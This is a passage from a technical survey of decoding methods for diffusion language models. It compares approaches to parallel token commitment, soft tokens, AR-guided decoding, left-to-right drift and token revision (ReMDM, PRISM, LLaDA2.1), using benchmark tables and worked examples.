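It can fail when a rule links three tokens. Suppose three blanks hold digits from 0 to 2, and the third must be the remainder when the sum of the first two is divided by 3. If all valid combinations are equally likely, knowing one digit doesn't help predict either of the others, so $D = 0$ for every pair. Yet three independent draws satisfy the rule only a third of the time. The confidence filter would prevent this error, since no digit would exceed 90 percent confidence.

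| Decoding rule for Dream-7B | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per step, lowest entropy first | 43.9% | 81.2% | 53.7% | 58.0% | 1.0 |
| One token per step, left to right | 45.7% | 80.7% | 55.5% | 57.8% | 1.3 |
| Two tokens per step, lowest entropy first | 39.7% | 76.7% | 31.1% | 43.8% | 1.5 |
| KLASS | 45.7% | 82.0% | 55.5% | 58.2% | 1.3 |
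| Dependency predictor | 47.5% | 82.8% | 54.9% | 57.6% | 1.9 |

The average speed excludes GSM8K, which Ringel and colleagues used to choose the settings. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions about many subjects. Committing two tokens at every step lowered Dream's HumanEval score by more than 22 points, while the predictor avoided this loss and was faster.

Much of the gain on MMLU-Pro over one-token decoding probably comes from the order in which tokens are fixed, since the predictor's decoder always includes the leftmost blank and plain left-to-right decoding also improved the score. The gain can't come from preserving dependence between tokens, because one-token decoding already preserves it.

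PUNT, by Azangulov and colleagues, finds independent tokens more directly, by running the model again to test them. According to Ringel and colleagues, this takes several passes per step, and the number of passes grows logarithmically with the number of blanks.

### Revealing the tokens that others need

A cautious decoder can run out of safe tokens while many blanks remain uncertain. Abu Ayoub and colleagues' method, AXON, then reveals a token that would help the others. For each uncertain blank $i$ and candidate $j$, it calculates

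$$w_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(1 - c_i)\,c_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention that $i$ gives to $j$, and $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the model's confidence at the two positions. The score is high when a doubtful blank attends strongly to a confident one. AXON steps in only when the ordinary decoder falls behind schedule or its chosen tokens give the doubtful blanks too little support.

They tested it with several decoders, including DAWN, which also estimates dependence from attention. The table shows GSM8K accuracy, with the average number of passes in brackets.

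| Decoding rule | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Dream-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| One token per pass | 77.9% (256) | 76.4% (256) |
| Confidence threshold | 78.4% (78) | 75.2% (62) |
| DAWN | 77.9% (55) | 73.2% (52) |
| DAWN with AXON | 77.4% (51) | 74.8% (51) |

Here, decoding was faster with dependence estimates than with a threshold, but not more accurate. Decoding with the threshold had lost very little accuracy, so there was almost none to recover.

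### Soft tokens

All these methods leave the predictions as they are and change only which ones the decoder commits. Soft tokens, the blended inputs mentioned earlier, change the predictions. In an ordinary diffusion model, every undecided position re-enters the network as an identical blank, and whatever the last pass learned about it is lost. A soft token mixes the blank's vector $e_{\text{mask}}$ with those of the leading candidates:

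$$e_{\text{soft}} = (1 - \lambda)\, e_{\text{mask}} + \lambda \sum_{k} p_k e_k$$

where $e_k$ is the vector of candidate $k$, $p_k$ is its share of the probability among the leading candidates, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the hint.

Earlier methods trained models to read such blends. Kawamura and colleagues wanted to use them in existing models without training, and found that simple averaging distorts the input. In LLaDA, the blank's vector and the candidates' average are almost at right angles, so the blend is usually shorter than either of them. They instead rotate the blank's vector part of the way towards the candidates and keep its length. With $\theta$ as the angle between the two, $\hat{e}$ as the direction of the blank's vector and $\hat{m}$ as that of the candidates' average, this gives

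$$e_{\text{soft}} = \lVert e_{\text{mask}} \rVert \left[ \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\, \hat{e} + \frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}\, \hat{m} \right]$$

The best settings for $\lambda$ were 0.1 to 0.3, which keep the vector recognisable as a blank.

In the "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars" test, one round of soft-token feedback changed the likeliest pair from "Harry Wars" to "Harry Potter".

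Kawamura and colleagues tested the usual explanation of soft tokens, which is that they preserve the model's uncertainty. If so, the new prediction should be an average of the predictions that each candidate would lead to, weighted by the candidates' probabilities. In all four models they tested, the real predictions were much closer to a multiplicative version, which averages the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, than to this average.

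Suppose the first blank is 60 percent "Harry" and 40 percent "Star", and each word makes its partner, such as "Potter" for "Harry", 99 percent likely at the second blank. If we ignore the blank marker's share, the ordinary average gives "Potter" 60 percent, so the uncertainty stays the same. The multiplicative average gives it 71 percent, which widens the small lead and moves the two positions towards the same title. This could also strengthen a false answer that happens to be ahead.

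The gains in accuracy were largest where parallel decoding had done a lot of damage:

| Tokens per step | Dream, HumanEval: plain | Dream, HumanEval: soft | LLaDA2.0-mini, GSM8K: plain | LLaDA2.0-mini, GSM8K: soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.7% | 50.6% | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| 4 | 17.7% | 32.3% | 83.1% | 87.4% |
| 8 | 3.1% | 14.0% | 49.8% | 54.2% |

Soft tokens need no extra passes because they reuse the predictions from the previous step, but they recover only part of the accuracy lost to parallel decoding. At four tokens per step, Dream with soft tokens solved 55 percent of the HumanEval problems that it could solve one token at a time, up from 29 percent without them.

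They can also be combined with better selection methods. Adding them to a confidence threshold or to EB-Sampler raised accuracy by 0.4 to 3.7 points. However, LLaDA with a threshold solved only 29.8 percent of the GSM8K problems in this experiment, while Abu Ayoub and colleagues measured 78.4 percent for the same model and threshold. Kawamura and colleagues did not divide the output into blocks, and Kim and colleagues report that LLaDA often ends its answers too early without blocks. Accuracy figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model and benchmark.

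### Bringing in a sequential model

An AR model already captures which words go together, so some decoders use one. Discrete Copula Diffusion (Anji Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines a diffusion model's single-token predictions with the dependence between tokens captured by a separate AR model, so that the diffusion model can take fewer steps. The method is named after the copula, which in statistics describes how variables vary together, separately from their individual distributions. Running the second model takes extra time, and users have no setting to trade quality for speed.

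Israel, Van den Broeck and Grover (2025), in *Accelerating Diffusion LLMs via Adaptive Parallel Decoding*, provide such a setting. Their decoder works from left to right. Dream draws tokens for all the remaining positions independently, and a much smaller AR model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, reads the draft and calculates how likely each token is after the ones before it. The decoder then mixes the two models' probabilities:

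$$p_T(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{diffusion}}(x)^{R}\; p_{\text{AR}}(x)^{1-R}$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The decoder draws a second version of the text from this mixture, using the same random numbers as for the draft, so the two versions agree wherever the distributions are similar. It keeps the draft up to the first disagreement and starts again from there. It always keeps the first token, which guarantees progress.

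Suppose Dream has drawn "New" and gives "York" and "Angeles" a probability of 50 percent each at the next position, while the AR model gives "Angeles" 0.1 percent after "New". With $R = 0.7$, a setting that Israel and colleagues used, the mixture lowers the probability of "New Angeles" in such cases from 50 percent to about 11 percent. With $R = 0.5$, it falls to about 3 percent. With a lower $R$, the decoder writes fewer bad combinations but accepts fewer tokens per step.

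On GSM8K, the method accepted more than five tokens per step on average while keeping accuracy at about 80 percent. Without it, Dream's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.8 percent when it went from one token per step to two. The method loses the ability to fill blanks in any order, runs a second model at every step and discards everything after the first disagreement. It was still faster than the AR model Qwen2.5 7B, producing 59 tokens a second in one example compared with Qwen's 37. Part of this speed came from storing intermediate results and shortening the row of blanks, not from parallel decoding. The two models must also divide text into the same tokens, which rules out LLaDA.

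The gain is smaller when the text is less predictable. With $R = 0.7$, the decoder accepted 7.6 tokens per step on GSM8K but only about three per step in each of three published examples of persuasive writing. One example recommends AI companions for people "who are isolated or isolated", a repetition that the check failed to reject. A 0.5-billion-parameter model can detect awkward phrasing but is unreliable at detecting false claims. The benchmarks cover mathematics and science questions, and Israel and colleagues did not count unsupported statements.

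Newer designs are meant to model the joint distribution without a complete second language model. Bansal and Sanghavi, for example, train a small sampling layer on top of a frozen diffusion model. Others add a coordination pass that adjusts the tokens to one another before the decoder commits them. Each design adds computation to every step, so it is worthwhile only if it saves enough steps.

### Why fast decoders drift towards left to right

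Israel and colleagues imposed left-to-right order deliberately, but diffusion models tend to follow it anyway. In *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) measured how often a decoder that always picks the most confident blank picks the leftmost one. Dream did so 92 percent of the time and LLaDA 73 percent. Adding Fast-dLLM raised these figures to 94 and 87 percent. In Guo and Tan's long factual texts, Dream followed left-to-right order less closely than LLaDA, but those texts came from base models, so the order probably depends on the model version and the task.

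This drift limits parallel decoding. If the model is confident only about the next few words, a fast decoder has to fix neighbouring tokens together, and neighbours often depend on one another. But forcing the model to decode in a random order made its accuracy on mathematics collapse.

Li and colleagues trace the drift to training data. They divided texts into segments $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and used an AR model to measure how much the earlier segments help to predict each later one, beyond what the prompt $x$ already reveals:

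$$\frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n=2}^{N} \Big[\log p(s_n \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{n-1}) - \log p(s_n \mid x)\Big]$$

A value near zero would mean that a model could write the segments in parallel. The value was high for ordinary web text and for worked mathematical solutions, and it rose as the solutions went on. Further training on long step-by-step solutions raised LLaDA's left-to-right share from 73 to 81 percent and Dream's from 92 to 93. These changes support the explanation, though Dream's is very small. Dream also started from the weights of an AR model, which may have biased it toward left-to-right order before any diffusion training.

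The proposed remedy, NAP, changes the training data. Each of 103,000 examples contains several independent solutions to the same problem, some with mistakes, followed by a summary with the correct answer. When the model answers a question, the decoder spreads its tokens over three solutions at every step, so it can't finish one before starting the next. The comparison model learned from the same solutions written as ordinary sequences.

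| Dream on GSM8K | 1 token per step | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.9% | 58.5% | 49.4% | 35.0% |
| Trained on ordinary sequences | 78.0% | 66.8% | 56.9% | 46.5% |
| NAP | 83.6% | 79.2% | 70.9% | 60.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the training data. At four tokens per step, a NAP-trained model with ordinary decoding scored 57.4 percent, and spreading the tokens over the three solutions added only 3.5 points. Spreading the tokens this way made the original model worse. LLaDA gained much less from NAP, scoring 56.1 percent at four tokens per step compared with 54.1 percent after ordinary training. The tests covered mathematics and difficult science questions and did not measure unsupported content.

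NAP also gains accuracy by comparing several attempts. With the total length held constant, Dream scored 75.4 percent with one solution and 83.6 percent with three. Most of the parallelism goes into writing the solutions side by side, which is safe because they don't depend on each other. Each solution has 330 positions, so at 256 steps the model fills only about 1.3 positions per step in each one, which is nearly sequential. Writing a single solution of the same length one token at a time would take only 330 steps.

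## Does letting a model revise its own tokens remove the errors?

Even careful decoding sometimes produces two tokens that don't fit together, and a standard masked diffusion model can't change either one afterward. Several newer designs allow revision, which repairs many local errors, such as broken syntax, but almost nobody has checked whether it also reduces false or unsupported content.

### Why a committed token stays

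Training hides tokens but never alters them, so every visible token in a training example is correct. Let $\alpha_t$ be the probability that a token is still visible at noise level $t$. When the process moves from level $t$ to a slightly lower level $s$, a position $z_t$ whose original token is $x$ changes according to

$$q(z_s \mid z_t, x) = \frac{\alpha_s - \alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_t}\, x + \frac{1 - \alpha_s}{1 - \alpha_t}\, z_t$$

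The two fractions are probabilities that add up to one. A blank becomes $x$ with the first probability and otherwise stays blank. At a visible position, $z_t$ is already $x$, so both terms give the same token and the token cannot change. Training therefore never shows the model an example of a revision, as *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) points out. During generation there is no original text, so the model's own choice takes the place of $x$, whether it is right or wrong.

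Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, describe a sentence that could begin "They sell" or "She sells". Parallel decoding can produce "She sell", and every later token then has to fit a phrase that is already wrong. If a later blank should hold "her" or "their", the model can match "She" or "sell" but not both. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, observed that errors also slow decoding, because a diffusion model becomes less confident after a mistake and commits fewer tokens per pass.

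### Returning tokens to blanks

Wang and colleagues' method, ReMDM, works with existing models and needs no training. In each pass, it turns a visible token back into a blank with probability $\sigma_t$, and it fills each blank with probability

$$\frac{\alpha_s - (1 - \sigma_t)\,\alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_t}$$

The filling rate is higher than usual to make up for the tokens the decoder removes. Suppose 50 of 100 positions are visible and the next pass should bring the total to 60. Without remasking, the decoder fills about 10 blanks. With $\sigma_t$ at 10 percent, it blanks about 5 visible tokens and fills about 15 positions. The proportion of blanks is the same as in ordinary masked diffusion, so the model still gets the kind of input it was trained on.

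In the simplest version, every visible token has the same chance of removal, which Wang and colleagues capped at 2 or 4 percent per pass for text. Another version favours doubtful tokens:

$$\sigma_t^{(i)} = \sigma_t\, \frac{e^{-\psi_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\psi_j}}$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the probability the model gave token $i$ when committing it. Because $\psi_i$ lies between 0 and 1, a token with a probability near 0 is at most 2.7 times as likely to be removed as one with a probability near 1, so the choice is still largely random. As in Mask-Predict, the score can also be out of date.

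For long runs, the decoder first fills about 90 percent of the text, then blanks and refills tokens while keeping that share constant, and fills in the rest at the end. The table shows MAUVE scores for small models writing passages of 1,024 tokens. MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones, and a score of 1 means a perfect match.

| Method | 128 passes | 512 passes | 1,024 passes | 4,096 passes |
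|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain masked diffusion | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| ReMDM | 0.057 | 0.350 | 0.403 | 0.656 |

An autoregressive model with the same architecture scored 0.760 on MAUVE. Plain masked diffusion gains nothing from more than one pass per token, while ReMDM keeps improving. Wang and colleagues preferred MAUVE to perplexity because repetitive text can score well on perplexity. Text consisting of "love love love" had a perplexity of 1.5, far better than the 14.8 of real text. But MAUVE doesn't measure whether statements are true.

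### Learning to recognise bad tokens

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, train a model to score its own tokens. Their method, PRISM, defines the quality of a token as the probability it would get if its own position were blank and the rest of the text stayed as it is:

$$g_i^*(y) = p(x_i = y_i \mid y_{\setminus i})$$

Here $y$ is the partly written text and $y_{\setminus i}$ is the same text with position $i$ blanked. In "I eat a apple strudel", the word "a" has a low score because "an" or "the" would be much more likely there.

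A masked diffusion model can already calculate this score, but only by blanking each token in turn, which takes one pass per token. PRISM adds a small network that estimates all the scores in one pass. It learns from examples made in three moves:

1. Take a real text and blank some of its tokens.
2. Let the model fill one of the blanks, at position $i$.
3. Set the label $b$ to 1 if the new token matches the original and to 0 if it doesn't.

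The scorer $g$ reads the filled-in text and learns to predict the label by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\, b \log g_i(y) + (1-b) \log (1 - g_i(y)) \,\big]$$

Kim and colleagues proved that the true quality $g^*$ is the only minimum of this loss. For a given filled-in text, the original token equals $y_i$ with probability $q = p(x_i = y_i \mid y_{\setminus i})$. The average loss is then $-q \log g - (1-q)\log(1-g)$, which is smallest when $g = q$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough scorer, the scores are therefore exact, even if the model that filled the blanks is poor. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that blanking the lowest-scoring tokens will lead to correct ones.

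During generation, each pass produces both predictions and scores, and the decoder blanks the lowest-scoring tokens while it fills other positions. Kim and colleagues tested PRISM on two coding benchmarks with LLaDA-8B-Instruct. The figures are percentages of problems solved. Every row uses the same fine-tuned model, so only the remasking rule differs.

| Remasking rule | HumanEval, 256 passes | 512 | 1,024 | MBPP, 256 passes | 512 | 1,024 |
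|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 34.1 | 36.6 | 18.2 | 27.8 | 31.9 |
| ReMDM, random | 26.2 | 34.8 | 42.5 | 19.7 | 28.5 | 32.9 |
| ReMDM, confidence | 25.6 | 34.1 | 36.6 | 20.1 | 29.0 | 32.5 |
| PRISM | 28.0 | 39.0 | 42.7 | 21.8 | 29.1 | 32.3 |

Kim and colleagues argue that PRISM helps most when there are few passes, because parallel decoding then causes more errors. With more passes, its gain over no remasking shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.4 on MBPP, but grows from 2.4 to 6.1 on HumanEval. With 1,024 passes, random remasking did about as well as the trained scorer. The confidence rule made no difference on HumanEval.

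PRISM also corrected 19 of the 26 syntax errors that the model made on HumanEval. Syntax errors suit the method because the surrounding tokens reveal them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can't fully capture errors that span a whole text, such as faulty reasoning. A false sentence whose words all fit together would get high scores throughout.

A correct token can also get a low score if many others would fit. Kim and colleagues argue that resampling such a token does no harm, since the alternatives are plausible too. Their argument is reasonable for wording, but a plausible alternative to a correct name or date is usually false.

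Another method, from *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026), trains one model both to fill blanks and to correct its output. This requires a second pass through the network during training. Doubling the training budget of an ordinary masked diffusion model did not produce the same gains, so extra computation alone doesn't explain them.

### Replacing tokens in place

Ant Group's LLaDA2.1 skips the blank and overwrites a wrong token directly. After each pass, the decoder finds the likeliest token at every position and applies two thresholds:

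- It fills a blank if the likeliest token's probability exceeds $\tau_{\text{mask}}$.
- It replaces a visible token if a different token is likeliest and that token's probability exceeds $\tau_{\text{edit}}$.

Bie and colleagues prepared the model for both tasks by training it to recover the original tokens in text where some had been blanked and others replaced at random. Its Speedy Mode sets a low $\tau_{\text{mask}}$ and relies on later edits to correct the draft. Quality Mode uses stricter thresholds. The table compares the 100-billion-parameter version with its predecessor, which can't edit. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge and BigCodeBench tests programming.

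| Model | Average of 33 benchmarks | Tokens per pass | TriviaQA | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.0-flash | 72.43 | 3.08 | 66.88 | 41.58 |
| LLaDA2.1-flash, Speedy Mode | 72.34 | 5.93 | 72.55 | 37.11 |
| LLaDA2.1-flash, Quality Mode | 73.54 | 3.64 | 72.93 | 39.21 |

Speedy Mode nearly doubles the number of tokens per pass with almost no change in the average score, although the programming score falls by more than four points. The 16-billion-parameter version loses 1.3 points on average. The rise on TriviaQA may not be due to editing, because LLaDA2.1 also received further training, including reinforcement learning, and the published results don't include a run without editing. Bie and colleagues warn that very low thresholds lead to "stuttering", such as repeated phrases, and that Speedy Mode can produce undesirable output in general chat.

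LLaDA2.1's editor is trained on random token replacements, which is a weakness, as training on artificial damage was for the Levenshtein Transformer. *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) argues that the editor can be poorly calibrated for the more fluent errors that occur in actual use, and proposes training it on the model's own errors.

Replacement also keeps the number of tokens fixed. When LLaDA 1.5 wrote "she drinks drinks after dinner", the right correction was to delete a word. An editor that can only replace might write "she drinks coffee after dinner", which is fluent but adds a detail that may not be in the source. *Beyond Replacement* (2026) therefore adds insertion and deletion. In one setting, the model fills every blank in a single pass and then corrects the draft only by editing it, much as the Levenshtein Transformer did.

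inclusionAI's *LLaDA2.2-flash*, the successor to LLaDA2.1, can also insert and delete. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, it scored 30.1 percent and generated 485 tokens a second. The AR model Ling-2.6-flash scored 31.9 percent at 283 tokens a second, even with a drafting technique to speed it up. inclusionAI still warns that low thresholds can increase repetition.

Finding the place to edit may be harder than choosing the new token. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) tested a diffusion model on making requested changes to existing programs. When the model chose its own token-level edits, only 5.2 percent of the programs passed, and half had syntax errors. In an earlier test with different scoring, about 30 percent of outputs were exact matches when the model was told which positions to change, and about zero when it had to choose where to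 insert tokens.

### Letting every token change

Uniform-noise diffusion builds revision into the model from the start. Instead of hiding tokens, training replaces them with random ones from a vocabulary of $K$ tokens:

$$q(z_t \mid x) = \alpha_t\, x + (1 - \alpha_t)\, \frac{\mathbf{1}}{K}$$

The vector $\mathbf{1}/K$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Generation starts from random tokens, and any of them can change in any pass. Nothing marks the wrong tokens, so the network has to predict both which ones to change and what to change them to.

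*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists worse perplexity as the main disadvantage of this extra task, although *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that the gap with masked diffusion shrinks as models grow. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) combines the two approaches by training on both blanks and random tokens.

DiffusionGemma is a uniform-noise model, according to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, yet it still produces runs of "the the the". Being free to change every token therefore doesn't always remove even an obvious error. Training may again be part of the reason. *Less Uniform Discrete Diffusion is More Powerful and Scalable* (2026) reports that its 7-billion-parameter uniform-noise model does not yet fully use its potential to correct itself, because the model's own errors differ from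 the random noise in its training data.

### Repairing one token or changing both

Suppose a model has written "New Angeles" where "New York" and "Los Angeles" were equally likely. If it predicts each word only from the other and changes both in the same pass, it gets "Los York", just as one layer could turn "danke Dank" into "vielen schön". The next pass turns "Los York" back into "New Angeles", and the model could alternate between the two indefinitely.

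PRISM also gives both words a score of zero, each given the other. If the decoder blanks only one of them, the next pass produces a real city name. If it blanks both and refills them together, it again chooses each word independently and fails half the time.

An editor like LLaDA2.1's also uses the word already in place. An ideal editor trained on random replacements would give "New York" and "Los Angeles" equal probability of being the original, because replacing one word in either could have produced the error. At each position, the two possible words would each get 50 percent. If the threshold for changing a word is higher than that, neither word changes and the error stays.

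The surrounding text can break the tie. If it mentions California and this raises the probability of "Los Angeles" to 90 percent, the most likely words are "Los" and "Angeles". Only "Los" differs from the current text, so a parallel edit repairs the name as long as the threshold is below 90 percent.

Random remasking rarely changes both words at once because it changes so few tokens per pass. If each token has a 4 percent chance of being remasked, a pass masks exactly one of the two words with a probability of 7.7 percent and both with a probability of 0.16 percent. But it may also miss the error, since with 20 such passes left, it has about a one-in-five chance of never selecting either word. Random remasking therefore needs many passes, which makes it poorly suited to a fast decoder.

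Adding a separate editing pass doesn't guarantee that the errors are removed either. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* describes one decoder that edits old tokens while it predicts new ones, and another that first writes the new tokens and then runs the model again to edit the whole text. The second decoder can take the newest tokens into account when it edits, but it still makes all the edits in parallel. The safe way to fix two conflicting tokens is to change one and run the model again before changing the other.

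### Gains in consistency, little evidence on facts

Whether revision helps depends on the method and the task. Kang and colleagues found no significant gain from ReMDM or another training-free remasking method on their queue tasks, while papers on trained methods report gains on mathematics and code. *Edit-Based Refinement for Parallel Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that trained editing raised LLaDA's scores by 11.6 points on HumanEval and 33.6 on GSM8K with one eighth of the usual steps. LLaDA solves roughly 78 percent of GSM8K when it decodes one token at a time, so the 33.6-point gain must start from a score that parallel decoding had already lowered a great deal.

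Nobody has run the trained methods on the queue tasks, so the contrast doesn't prove that training makes the difference. The Shuffle formulas suggest why ReMDM failed there. If a decoder places two of ten names per step, the first names have a confidence of 10 percent, while the last two, which are the most likely to duplicate each other, have 50 percent. Kang and colleagues set ReMDM to revise the token with the lowest confidence, so it would tend to pick an early name and leave the duplicate in place. However, WINO, another training-free decoder that can revoke its tokens, achieved a better balance of speed and quality on ParallelBench than a confidence threshold.

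As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of revision on a benchmark designed to count hallucinations. Guo and Tan, who partly blame the lack of revision for the errors they found, left that test to future work. *TRACESTEER* (2026) aims to reduce hallucination in diffusion models, but it adjusts the model's internal states before the model commits tokens, so it doesn't test revision.

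The closest result comes from Wang and colleagues, who used ReMDM with LLaDA-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test factual knowledge. They measured how much more each answer's wording resembled the correct answers than plausible wrong ones. This difference rose from 27.1 to 29.5 points on one version of ROUGE. The gain is statistically significant but small, and word overlap doesn't measure how many false answers became true.

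Revision also probably helps less with factual errors than with inconsistency. When a diffusion model gave Philadelphia as the American capital and kept that answer, a rule based on the model's own probabilities would have given no reason to revise it.

One of Bie and colleagues' experiments fits this expectation. They let LLaDA2.1 go back and edit earlier blocks of text in light of later ones, without changing the model's weights. The larger version's score on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose from 84.2 to 88.2. TriviaQA scores barely changed, going from 72.55 to 72.45 for the larger version and from 53.33 to 53.41 for the smaller one. However, TriviaQA answers are short and may often fit in a single block, which would leave few earlier blocks to edit.
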